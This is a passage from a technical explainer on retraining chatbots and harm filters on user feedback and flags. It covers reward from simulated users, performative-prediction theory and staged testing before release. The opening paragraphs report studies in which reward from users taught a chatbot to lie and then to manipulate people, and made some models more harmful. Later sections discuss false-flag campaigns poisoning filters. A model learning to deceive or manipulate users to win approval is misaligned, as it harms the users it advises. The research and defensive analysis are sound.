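- **Removing harmful conversations.** Another language model chose which conversations to exclude from training. This often helped, and it stopped the booking chatbot from lying. But the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, which the other model found harder to recognise as harmful.

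*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of these settings and tested eleven models with up to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour. Larger models did less harm in the therapy setting, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. But they did more harm when acting as an ordinary chatbot that gave advice about risky choices (+0.81) or answered political questions (+0.72).

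Safety training, not just size, seems to have protected the larger therapy chatbots, since two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues think their training method also helped because it compared several answers to the same prompt and so could reinforce only behaviour the model already showed. Williams and colleagues instead used KTO in a way that picked out the best-rated conversations from a large batch, and these could include a rare harmful one.

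Neither protection was reliable. In the setting about risky choices, the larger models were better at noticing from a person's writing style that the person wanted approval. Telling the model it was a therapist weakened the link between model size and harm in that setting. Most standard safety tests didn't predict which models would turn harmful, and some models showed no sign of the problem before training but developed it later.

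The simulated users also tended to give lower ratings to warnings, refusals and, in the two advice settings, suggestions to see a professional. Real users may respond differently. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people flattered chatbots less than the chatbots flattered them, while simulated users flattered them more. The training experiments therefore show how training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would happen in a real service.

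Users may also misuse feedback deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that feedback from ordinary users can implant false claims in small models.

### What written complaints add

Many users explain what was wrong in their next message, which gives a developer more information than a button press. Researchers disagree about how useful these messages are for training.

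Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chatbot conversations. They had a stronger model write new answers that took users' complaints into account, then trained a model on those answers. The training improved results on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

Praise could be misleading. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and the researchers noticed that people often praised a model for complying with an improper request. Rewarding every answer that users praised would therefore reward some harmful ones. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere, so most complaints in these conversations were about poor answers.

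In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that earlier researchers underestimated the value of complaints because they measured improvement badly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. The table shows how often the revisions fixed the problem in each case.

| Source of the problem | Model | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
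|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the researchers inserted | Large | 86% | 96% |
| Errors the researchers inserted | Small | 43% | 78% |
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |

In real conversations where only the revision written with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge comparing the two revisions preferred the correct one 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A company that used such a judge to decide whether complaints were worth training on could wrongly conclude that they were not.

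Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In one comparison, a reward model preferred answers written with the complaint 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it didn't.

The figures for real conversations are less certain than those for inserted errors. Human annotators agreed only weakly with the automated verdicts on whether a revision had fixed a real problem (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For inserted errors, agreement was 0.81.

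Even an accurate complaint may not apply to anyone else. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks may want cheese. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should change the answer for everyone.

Training on larger collections of user feedback looks promising for general quality. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. It matched or beat conventional reward models, and it improved with feedback from more users. Irrelevant messages may also be less of a problem than they seem. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that learns from the user's next message, and messages unrelated to the answer had almost no effect on training. However, neither result shows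 that users would complain about harm they can't see or don't mind.

### Reward, correction or test case

A developer can reward the generator for avoiding flags, ask experts to correct flagged answers, or keep flagged conversations only as tests.

| Use of the flag | What the generator trains on | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Actual or predicted flags | Computing | More refusals, or harm that users don't flag |
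| Prompt for a correction | An answer written by an expert | Experts' time | Experts' mistakes, and no examples of unflagged harm |
| Test case only | Nothing from the flag | Reviewing and labelling | Slower improvement, and no tests of unflagged harm |

Using flags as a reward takes the fewest resources but is the hardest option to control. In Meta's experiment, safety declined despite a separate safety reward. A developer who uses flags this way should give them a small weight and measure both harm and unnecessary refusals without relying on flags.

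Expert corrections suit the paracetamol answer much better. A pharmacist can write an answer with the right dose, and supervised fine-tuning on it directly makes that answer more likely. Engineers can also pair the correction with the flagged answer and use a preference loss such as this one, which *KTO* discusses:

loss = −log σ(β(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ measure how much training has changed the log-probabilities of the correction and the flagged answer. The loss depends only on the difference between them, so it can fall because the flagged answer becomes less likely, even if the correction becomes no more likely. This is a good reason to fine-tune on the correction as well.

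When a request really is harmful, the correction can explain the problem or give a safe answer instead of flatly refusing. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split refusals into the statement of refusal and the explanation for it. Training only on the explanations reduced unnecessary refusals and rarely made the model less safe. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe answers where possible rather than refuse outright. It reported that this made the model safer, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and much more helpful than a model trained to refuse. Xue and colleagues' results suggest also adding, for each harmful request, a few similar but harmless ones with helpful answers.

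Writing corrections for the 50 correct flags in the earlier example would take 12.5 hours at 15 minutes each, plus the time needed to separate those flags from the 500 false ones. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a faster approach, in which a model uses the user's follow-up message to rewrite an unsatisfactory answer. Training then favors the rewrite over the original. This is reasonable when the user objects to tone or missing detail, but when the user disputes a medicine dose, someone should check that the user was right.

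Using flagged conversations only as tests prevents a false flag from training the generator directly, but an unchecked false flag could still distort the results. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors and reported that it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. The model became ChatGPT's default in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

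In tests like this, both the old and new versions of the generator should answer every question afresh, preferably several times. Suppose the old version gives the wrong dose one time in five on any given question, and users flag some of those mistakes. Every correctly flagged conversation contains an error, but if the same version answered those questions again, only about 20% of its answers would be wrong. Comparing the new version's answers with the flagged ones would then suggest that retraining had cut errors by 80%, even if it had changed nothing.

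A developer can train the generator on corrections to some flagged conversations and test it on others, but should keep near-duplicates in the same set. If the nurse's question is in the training set and a colleague's almost identical question is in the test set, the new generator could pass by repeating the pharmacist's correction and still get the dose wrong for a child.

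## Where repeated retraining settles

Each retraining changes what users see and flag, which changes the data for the next retraining. Over many rounds, a filter's scores might settle, swing back and forth or keep rising. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out conditions under which repeated retraining settles.

### Stable models and optimal models

The theory starts from a distribution map, written D(θ). Here θ stands for a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the data the company will collect after deploying that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every model. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption and study what they call repeated risk minimization:

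θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ)

A stable point is a model that this procedure leaves unchanged. An optimal point is the model with the lowest loss when we judge each model on the data it would produce. An adaptation of the paper's coin-tossing example shows that the two can differ.

Suppose a filter scores two kinds of answer, and reviewers see the scores. When both kinds score 50%, reviewers label 60% of one kind harmful and 40% of the other. Each percentage-point change in a score moves the share labelled harmful by 0.3 points in the same direction. The stable filter gives scores of 64.3% and 35.7%, which match the labels exactly. The optimal filter gives scores of 75% and 25%, but reviewers then label 67.5% and 32.5% harmful, so both scores are off by 7.5 points. The optimal filter still has a lower average squared error (0.225 compared with 0.230), because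 more extreme scores make reviewers agree more, which makes their labels easier to predict.

The survey *Performative Prediction* calls this steering, as opposed to learning. A developer should not want either kind of filter for its own sake, since both definitions measure agreement with labels, which may be wrong about harm. The survey compares stable points to echo chambers. A company that retrains a stable filter on fresh labels will find nothing to correct.

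### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

εβ/γ < 1

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or how sharply it curves upwards around its minimum. The sharper the curve, the less the best model moves when the data shift.

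Each retraining reduces the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ of what it was. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten retrainings remove at least 99.9% of the distance. If it is 0.9, removing 90% can take 22 retrainings. Under somewhat different conditions on the loss, the stable and optimal points are also close together when ε is small. This closeness is not guaranteed when feedback is strong. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites worst cases in which the stable model has the highest loss of any model.

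A blocking threshold can violate the condition, because a tiny change in score across the threshold causes a large change in the data. Suppose a filter blocks answers about doses when their score is 0.5 or more, and engineers count every unflagged answer as harmless. If the score is 1, users see none of these answers, so all the new labels are "harmless" and the next score is 0. Users then see all of them, and if they flag every one, the next score is 1 again. Perdomo and colleagues give the same 1, 0, 1, 0 sequence as an example with no stable point.

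The theorem also does not directly cover most modern filters, because a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters. Later work partly avoids this problem by studying changes in the model's predictions rather than in its parameters.

### A formula for the filter's score

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes this approach. Consider one kind of content, such as answers that mention a dose. Let *f* be the deployed filter's score for it, and suppose that

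average label = *s* + *b* × *f*

where a harmful label counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0. The stable signal *s* is the part of the labels that does not depend on the filter. The feedback strength *b* is how far the labels move when the score moves. If *b* is 0.8, raising the score by 0.10 raises the share of harmful labels by 8 percentage points.

Retraining chooses the new score *a* that minimises the average of

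(*a* − label)² + *d* × *a*²

The penalty *d*, which is 0 or more, pulls scores towards 0. At the minimum the slope is zero, so *a* − (*s* + *b* × *f*) + *d* × *a* = 0, which gives

*f*(next) = (*s* + *b* × *f*) / (1 + *d*)

The score stops changing once *f*(next) equals *f*, which happens when *f* = *s*/(1 + *d* − *b*). Each retraining multiplies the distance from that value by *b*/(1 + *d*), so the score settles there if *b* is between −(1 + *d*) and 1 + *d*.

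The table works through three illustrative cases with *s* = 0.10, no penalty and a starting score of 0.10.

| Retrainings | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.8 | *b* = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.244 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.295 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.194 | 0.336 | 0.074 |
| Settles at | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.056 |

*b* could be positive if reviewers see the score and lean towards it, or negative if a filter hides high-scoring content, so that users flag less of it. A negative *b* makes the score overshoot in alternate directions. At −0.8 the swings die away, but at −1.2 they would grow until the score hit 0 and then flipped between 0 and 0.10 for ever. If *b* is 1 or more and there is no penalty, the score climbs until it reaches 1.

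In the *b* = 0.8 column, the settled score of 0.50 matches the labels exactly, because 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.50. If only 10% of these answers are harmful, the score is five times too high, but a test against fresh labels would show no error.

Strong feedback does not always inflate scores. Suppose 80% of the labels repeat the filter's verdict, in proportion to its score, while reviewers judge the other 20% independently and correctly. With 10% of answers harmful, *s* is 0.02 and *b* is still 0.8, so the score settles at 0.02/0.2, or 0.10, which is the true rate. The filter's influence replaces some of the independent judgement instead of adding to it. To tell whether its scores are too high, a company therefore needs to know the true rate of harm as well as *b*. It can estimate that rate from independently labelled examples.

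### Campaigns and penalties

Feedback can magnify a false-flag campaign. Suppose a campaign raises *s* from 0.10 to 0.15 while *b* is 0.8. The settled score rises from 0.50 to 0.75, so a change of 5 percentage points in the labels becomes a change of 25 points in the score. If the blocking threshold is 0.6, the filter starts blocking all answers of this kind. The collective-action bound covers a single round of training, but later rounds could enlarge a partial success in this way.

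With a penalty of *d* = 0.5, the score settles at 0.14 without the campaign and 0.21 with it, both well below the threshold of 0.6. But the penalty shrinks every score, including those of truly harmful answers, and the campaign still raises the score by half, as before. A developer who noticed more harmful answers getting through might lower the threshold in proportion, to about 0.17, and the campaign would succeed again. Hardt similarly concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of items by their stable signal but not the absolute numbers.

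Engineers can instead pull scores towards a reference score *r*, such as one from a filter trained only on the anchor set. Replacing *d* × *a*² with *d* × (*a* − *r*)² makes the score settle at (*s* + *d* × *r*)/(1 + *d* − *b*). With *r* = 0.10, *b* = 0.8 and a heavy penalty of *d* = 2, the score settles at 0.14 without the campaign and 0.16 with it. The filter then responds more slowly to new harm. If these answers really became dangerous and *s* rose to 0.40, the score would reach only 0.27 until someone updated the anchor set.

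### When feedback differs between groups

Reviewers who know a dialect poorly may rely more on the filter's score, which gives that dialect a higher *b*. Suppose posts by groups A and B both have an *s* of 0.10 and a starting score of 0.10, but *b* is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. After one retraining, the scores are 0.12 for A and 0.18 for B. With repeated retraining, they settle at 0.125 and 0.50, so B's score is four times A's even though the stable signal is the same for both.

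Even the ranking can come out wrong. In the next table, A's posts have twice the stable signal of B's.

| | A's posts | B's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable signal *s* | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Feedback strength *b* | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Settled score with no penalty | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Settled score with *d* = 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.143 |

Without a penalty, B's posts end up with the higher score. The penalty weakens the effect of *b*, which restores the right order by a small margin. This is a better reason to use a penalty than its effect on campaigns.

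Only the order of cases matters in a review queue. Hardt proves that this order approaches that of the stable signal, however strong the positive feedback is, if engineers rescale all the scores to a fixed overall size after each retraining. This can be slow. If the filter's influence is nine times as strong as the stable signal, the remaining error, measured as an angle between the two sets of scores, is guaranteed to shrink by only about a tenth per round. The basic result also assumes the same *b* for all content, so it would not help with B's posts in the table.

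### Measuring the feedback

If nothing else changes, two retrainings are enough to calculate *b*, even before the scores settle. The first three scores in the *b* = 0.8 column were 0.100, 0.180 and 0.244. The changes between them were 0.080 and 0.064, and the second divided by the first is 0.8. With a penalty, *b* is this ratio multiplied by 1 + *d*. The stable signal here is 0.180 − 0.8 × 0.100 = 0.100.

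This method can easily give a wrong estimate of *b*. If a campaign lifted *s* to 0.15 just before the second retraining, the third score would be 0.294 and *b* would appear to be 1.43, wrongly suggesting that runaway growth was about to begin. Sampling error also matters more as the changes in the score shrink, and by the tenth retraining they are only about 0.01.

A randomised experiment is safer. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, propose adding a little random noise to a live system's predictions and checking whether its later predictions follow the noise. Nothing else in the world depends on the noise, so any relationship must be feedback. To measure *b* for a filter, a company could relate each label to the noise in the score that preceded it:

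estimated *b* = covariance of labels and noise / variance of noise

The standard error is roughly the standard deviation of the labels, divided by the standard deviation of the noise and by the square root of the number of labels. If 10% of labels are "harmful", their standard deviation is 0.3. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 then takes about 14,400 labels if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and 90,000 if it has a standard deviation of 0.02. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes the same trade-off, in which more noise improves the measurement but worsens predictions for users. Wager and colleagues reduce the noise required by first removing the part of the outcome that the original prediction already explains.

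On a chatbot, noise in blocking decisions would let through some answers that the filter should have stopped. Noise in the scores that reviewers see carries less risk, provided the company keeps the resulting labels out of training. A simpler version shows reviewers random verdicts. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give a formula for how many cases such a test needs:

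*N* = 3.84 × [2(*p* + *q*) − (*p* + *q*)²] / [2(*p* − *q*)²]

*N* is the number of cases per verdict, *p* and *q* are the shares that reviewers label harmful after seeing each verdict, and 3.84 is the usual cut-off for significance at the 5% level. If reviewers label 30% of cases harmful after seeing "harmful" and 20% after seeing "harmless", *b* is about 0.1 and *N* is 144. If the shares are 21% and 20%, *N* is about 12,500. With these sample sizes, the test would detect the effect only about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes roughly twice as many cases.

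Gower-Winter and Krempl stress that weak effects may be impossible to detect with any practical number of cases. Under the formula for scores, missing a weak effect matters little for a single filter, because a *b* of 0.01 raises the settled score by only 1%. A more serious weakness is that the test assumes the effect is the same everywhere. If reviewers followed the verdict for one group's posts and reacted against it for another's, the two effects could cancel out and the test would detect no effect.

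Existing logs are less reliable than an experiment. The survey *Performative Prediction* explains that a company can separate feedback from other causes only if it recorded its predictions, and that it generally cannot do so if the scores vary smoothly and contain no randomness. Sharp thresholds can help, as they did in the Wikipedia study.

### Where the formula fits badly

Hardt gives the quality of a video as an example of a stable signal. With flags, the stable signal may be steady prejudice instead of harm. In the earlier two-group example, B's ordinary posts drew more than four times as many flags as A's. That difference doesn't depend on the filter, so retraining on raw flags would preserve it. A flagging campaign that never stops would also become part of the stable signal.

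Outright blocking can violate an assumption in Hardt's proof called common support. The deployed filter may change how often each kind of content appears, but every kind must keep appearing. If the filter blocks every answer about a drug and nobody reviews blocked answers, no new labels arrive for those answers and the formula no longer describes the score. Reviewing a random 2% of blocked outputs restores the assumption. The reviewed answers are rarer than before, which does not change where the score settles in the mathematics but makes it noisier in practice.

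The score the filter settles at also depends on the shape of the reviewers' response. Classifiers often train on a loss based on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that content is harmful. Hardt shows that the same formula applies to log-odds if the log-odds of a harmful label depend on the filter's log-odds in the same straight-line way. But this can reverse the direction of the error. With a stable signal of 10% and *b* = 0.5, the version without log-odds settled at 20%, above the signal. In log-odds, the signal is −2.2 and the filter settles at −4.4, a score of about 1.2%, which is below the signal. A company therefore has to find out how reviewers respond at several scores before it can predict even the direction of the error.

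*s* and *b* may keep changing, partly because users adapt to the filter. Hardt shows that the influence of the original filter still fades as long as the feedback stays safely below 1 + *d*, but the scores may follow the changes without ever settling. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models people who alter their posts to follow a harmful trend. Each moves towards the trend until the benefit no longer justifies the effort. If the filter would block the result, many of them instead post the nearest version it allows, so posts gather at its boundary.

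Ahmadi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the filter stops people from following the trend further, and they recommend placing the boundary where it affects many posts. Finding the best such filter is NP-hard even for simple filters, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist. For a company that keeps retraining, having many posts at the boundary is a drawback, because a small shift in the boundary would block or release many of them at once. This sensitivity can stop retraining from settling.

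### The filter and generator as two learners

When a company retrains both its filter and its generator, each changes the data the other learns from. Systems with several learners can be unstable even when no one intends harm. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes this danger for competing predictors, such as financial institutions forecasting the same market.

*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) arranges these influences in a matrix. Each entry is an upper limit on how far one learner's best next version can move when another learner's current version changes by one unit. The values in the table are invented.

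| | Change in the current filter | Change in the current generator |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the next filter | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Effect on the next generator | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Either system would settle if retrained alone, because its effect on itself, 0.5, is below 1, but the two may not settle if retrained together. That depends on the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks each round. When both learners affect themselves with strength 0.5, the radius is 0.5 plus the square root of the product of the two cross-effects, here 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that retraining converges to a single stable combination if the radius is below 1.

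The radius depends only on effects that form complete loops. If the company trained the generator entirely on experts' corrections, chosen without regard to what the filter allowed, the filter would have no effect on the generator and the radius would fall to 0.5. Retraining the two in turn, instead of at the same time, would not remove the loop. A penalty that increases the curvature of a learner's loss can also lower the radius. If the curvature is 1, a penalty that adds 0.5 to only the filter's curvature lowers the radius to 0.91.

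Even with a radius below 1, the system can change sharply before it settles. If the generator affects the filter with strength 5 and the filter affects the generator with strength 0.01, the radius is 0.72, but a small change in the generator could still move the filter five times as far in the next round. A system with a radius above 1 may still be stable, because the entries are upper limits and real effects may offset each other. However, Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed systems above the threshold in which losses accumulate steadily for a time under every learning method.

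The matrix's entries are harder to measure than *b*. A company would need to know how the filter's training would have changed under a different generator, and this is hard to isolate because news events and new users affect both the filter and the generator. The theorem also assumes strongly convex losses, which large generators do not have. For a chatbot company, the matrix is more useful for finding feedback loops worth cutting than for calculating whether the system is safe.

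### When no single model is stable

Above the threshold, finding a stable model can be extremely hard even if one exists. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the problem is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is only slightly greater than 1. This makes it as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, a problem for which researchers do not expect a fast method. The result holds even with squared loss and data that shift linearly.

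That is consistent with Hardt's basic formula, which gives an answer immediately for almost any *b*, because the formula treats each kind of content separately and puts no limits on the score. The hard problems have many parameters that affect each other and must stay within bounds. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn against simply adding a large enough penalty, since this may remove the stable models that were worth finding.

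Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. The models come from a "no-regret" algorithm, which learns continually and whose average loss eventually comes close to, or beats, that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If a company saves every version the algorithm produces and picks one at random for each prediction, the mixture is stable on average, meaning that no fixed model would have done appreciably better on the data the mixture generates. The result holds however people respond, even if their responses jump suddenly at a threshold.

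One such algorithm retrains on all the data so far instead of only the latest batch. In the example where the score alternated between 1 and 0, the score now approaches 0.5. If the filter blocks at 0.5, the score hovers around the threshold, so one version blocks the dangerous answers and another lets them through. The loss doesn't include the number of people who received a lethal dose, so this mixture of versions is stable as long as its average error is hard to reduce.

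Keeping all the old data has another drawback if much of it came from the system itself. Hardt analysed language models that train on a mixture of fresh human text and their own output. Suppose 10% of each round's new data is fresh human text. If the company trains only on the latest round, the original model's error almost disappears after 100 rounds. If it keeps everything, and the first dataset was as large as each later addition, about two thirds of that error remains. A filter that trains on its own old verdicts could have the same problem.

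Farina and Perdomo extend their result to several learners. If the filter and the generator both use no-regret algorithms, neither could have done much better on average with one fixed version, however strongly they affect each other. Another extension covers people whose responses depend on every earlier version, such as users who have lost faith in flagging. Both results are weaker than convergence because the versions may keep changing indefinitely. The standard no-regret methods require convex losses, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to neural networks.

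### Evidence from deployed systems

Most tests of this theory use simulated responses. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but simulated how applicants would change their details to get a loan. Gower-Winter and Krempl added artificial feedback to real datasets on subjects such as diabetes and loans. These experiments can confirm that the mathematics works as described, but they can't measure how strongly people react to a real system.

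Wager and colleagues tested their method on a predictor running in a search engine and judged its feedback estimates reasonable. The method especially suits large companies because it can detect feedback through routes nobody has thought of, including other classifiers that use the same predictions.

The theory's difficulty with thresholds matters in practice. Farina and Perdomo cite a study of Wisconsin public schools, where a model predicted which students would graduate and schools often gave extra help to those below a cutoff. The chance of graduating jumped at the cutoff, with students just below it doing better than the prediction alone would suggest. Wikipedia's highlights produced similar jumps in reverts, so a smooth *b* would describe neither system well.

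None of these systems was a harm filter retrained on flags. The closest figure for reviewers comes from the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, in which showing workers GPT-4's suggestions raised the share of those suggestions they chose from 40% to more than 80%. That roughly implies a *b* of at least 0.4. If the effect adds to reviewers' own judgement, a *b* of 0.4 would make the settled score two thirds higher than the stable signal.

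## Testing, releasing and reversing a retrained system

The mathematics of retraining can't tell a company whether a particular new filter is better than the old one, so the company has to test each version before everyone uses it. A cautious release goes in this order:

1. Freeze the flag data and record exactly which examples went into training.
2. Score the old and new models on an anchor set, whose labels do not depend on flags.
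3. Run both models silently on the same live traffic, and inspect every topic whose block rate jumped.
4. Release the new model to a small share of users.
5. Keep a comparison group on the old model.
6. Return to the old model if the results cross limits that the company set in advance.

Bursztein recommended anchor sets, silent runs and small live trials as defences against attackers who pollute training data. Sincere but mistaken flags can damage a filter in the same way, so the tests are worth running even if a company knows of no attackers.

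### Freezing the flag data

Users keep submitting flags while engineers retrain the filter. If each training run uses the latest flags, two runs of the same code can produce different filters, and nobody will know why. The company should therefore choose a cut-off date, save a copy of the data and leave later flags for the next round. The copy needs to include the labels, the source of each label and the weights used in training.

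*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends that organisations verify a model again each time user feedback goes into it. It also recommends storing a hash of each dataset (a short code that changes if anyone alters the data), having whoever revises the data sign the revision digitally, and recording the revision in a log that nobody can edit.

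These measures can't detect a flag that was already false when the company stored it. But if investigators later find a group of accounts used to submit dishonest flags, they can use the records to identify which versions of the filter were trained on those flags.

### Building an anchor set

The harmless examples in an anchor set can come from a random sample of real outputs, including some that the filter blocked. Harmful examples are harder to collect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% in the share of harmful answers the filter catches takes about 680 harmful examples per model. In the invented service, where one answer in 1,000 is harmful, finding that many at random would mean reading 680,000 answers. Most of the harmful examples will therefore have to come from high-scoring outputs, old cases that reviewers have confirmed, known attacks and examples that experts write. A filter's results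 on such a collection can be used to compare versions, but they do not estimate how much harm gets through on the live service.

People who know the subject should label the examples. That means a pharmacist for the paracetamol answers and dialect speakers for posts in their dialect. At least two people should judge each example without seeing the flags, the filter's score or each other's verdict. Where they disagree, the company should keep both labels.

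If engineers use some anchor examples to correct the training, they need to test the filter on different ones.

Testers can reuse a filter's anchor labels for many releases because the examples stay the same. For a generator, they can reuse only the questions, and someone has to judge the new answers at each release.

### How an anchor set goes wrong

An anchor set gets out of date as users ask about new things and attackers change their wording. A label can also become wrong, for instance if a health agency lowers the recommended dose. The set may also become too easy because engineers keep choosing whichever filter scores best on it. Suppose they use 680 examples to test 20 filters that each catch 90% of harmful answers. If the filters' mistakes are unrelated, the best one will score about 92% by luck.

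The company can renew the test set by replacing a tenth of it every month with newly labelled examples, while keeping a core unchanged so that it can compare versions over several years. It should score both the old and new models on the renewed set, because otherwise a change in the examples could look like a change in the filter. Keeping a further set hidden from engineers until just before a release would limit the effect of choices that scored well by chance.

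*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proposes a way to notice between renewals that a filter no longer suits its traffic. It estimates how likely each of the filter's verdicts is to be correct under a written policy, and these estimates also signal drift without new labels. A company could use this signal to decide when to collect more examples, but estimates made without new labels could be wrong about a new kind of harm.

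The same paper points out that there is no agreed formal definition of safety for language models, so in practice "unsafe" means whatever the filter flags. With an anchor set, it means whatever the people who wrote the policy and labelled the examples consider unsafe. If they think chatbots should never discuss doses, a filter that blocks the nurse's question will score well. The company can reveal disagreements between groups of labellers by scoring the filter against each group's labels separately. If a new filter matches 96% of group A's labels but only 81% of group B's, someone has to decide whose judgement should count, because more testing won't settle it.

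### How many examples a test needs

Suppose the old filter wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable answers, and the company wants to notice if the new one blocks 2%. When each model is tested on separate examples, the number needed per model is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.01 and *p*₂ is 0.02. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (its power). The test therefore needs about 2,300 acceptable examples per model.

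The company needs that many for each group it wants to protect. If group B makes up only a tenth of a mixed sample, doubling B's wrongful blocks raises the overall rate from 1% to only 1.1%.

Paired testing, in which the old and retrained models score the same examples, usually needs fewer examples than testing each model on a separate set. Examples that both models block or both allow don't help determine which model is worse, so the test uses only those on which they disagree. The more the two models' mistakes overlap, the fewer random disagreements there are to hide a rise in the error rate.

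| Overlap between the models' mistakes | Only the new model wrongly blocks | Only the old model wrongly blocks | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model repeats all the old one's mistakes | 1% | 0% | 780 |
| The new model repeats half of them | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1,570 |
| The mistakes are unrelated | 1.98% | 0.98% | 2,300 |

Even in the last row, reviewers label 2,300 examples in total instead of 4,600. A retrained filter normally shares most of its training data with the one it replaces, so we should expect a lot of overlap.

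A test on several thousand conversations can miss an increase in refusals that matters at scale. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that adding Anthropic's new filters to Claude raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. Anthropic said the increase was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero. If Claude had refused 1% of conversations without the filters, an unpaired test would have needed about 12,800 conversations per version to detect that increase reliably. At a million conversations a day, 0.38 points would be 3,800 extra refusals.

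In the sample, the rise amounts to 19 conversations. If the filters had only added refusals, all 19 would have changed from answered to refused, and a paired test would easily have detected the change. But Claude's own refusals can vary between runs, so conversations could have changed in both directions.

### Running both filters on the same traffic

In a silent comparison, also called a shadow deployment or dark launch, the new filter scores live traffic but cannot block anything. Anthropic tested a later filter this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

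Wrongful-block rates this low are hard to study with an anchor set, because detecting a doubling from 0.05% to 0.1% takes about 47,000 acceptable examples per model in an unpaired test. A service with a million answers a day produces that many in just over an hour. If both filters run on those answers, reviewers need to read only a sample of the ones on which the filters disagree.

Suppose that in one day the new filter blocks 2,000 answers that the old one allows, and the old filter blocks 1,000 that the new one allows. Reviewers read 200 answers from each set, without knowing which filter blocked them, and extrapolate to the full sets.

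| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked only by the new filter | 1,800 | 200 |
| Blocked only by the old filter | 600 | 400 |

The new filter wrongly blocks 1,200 more harmless answers than the old one and lets through 200 more harmful ones. It looks stricter because it blocks 1,000 more answers in total. Comparing the two filters can't identify harmful answers that both miss, so the company still needs its random sample of what users saw.

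The company should also compare block rates by topic. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, says that attacks meant to degrade a whole model usually show up in ordinary accuracy measures, while targeted attacks change its predictions in only a few cases. Suppose the service generates 100 answers a day about the small religious community, and a false-flag campaign has raised the number blocked from 1 to 45. The service's total daily blocks rise from 10,890 to 10,934, an increase of 0.4% that would probably go unnoticed.

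If the company tests 1,000 topics at the 5% level, about 50 will seem to have changed even if none has. Reviewers can start with the biggest changes and read the answers. They should also look for patterns among the disagreements, because attackers may choose a subject that isn't on the company's list.

A silent run works less well for a generator. The new model can write an alternative answer to each question, but the user will reply to the answer they saw. Silent runs also can't show how people will react to either kind of model, because reviewers and users respond only to the version in service.

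### Releasing to a few users

The company can first see those reactions in a small live release. It should randomly assign each account to the new or old version, so that nobody's chatbot changes between conversations. If the filter and generator have both changed, it should test each change separately and the two together.

The comparison group shows what would have happened without the new version. If flags about paracetamol fall by 40% among people using the new version and by 35% in the comparison group, most of the drop probably has another cause, such as the end of a drug scare.

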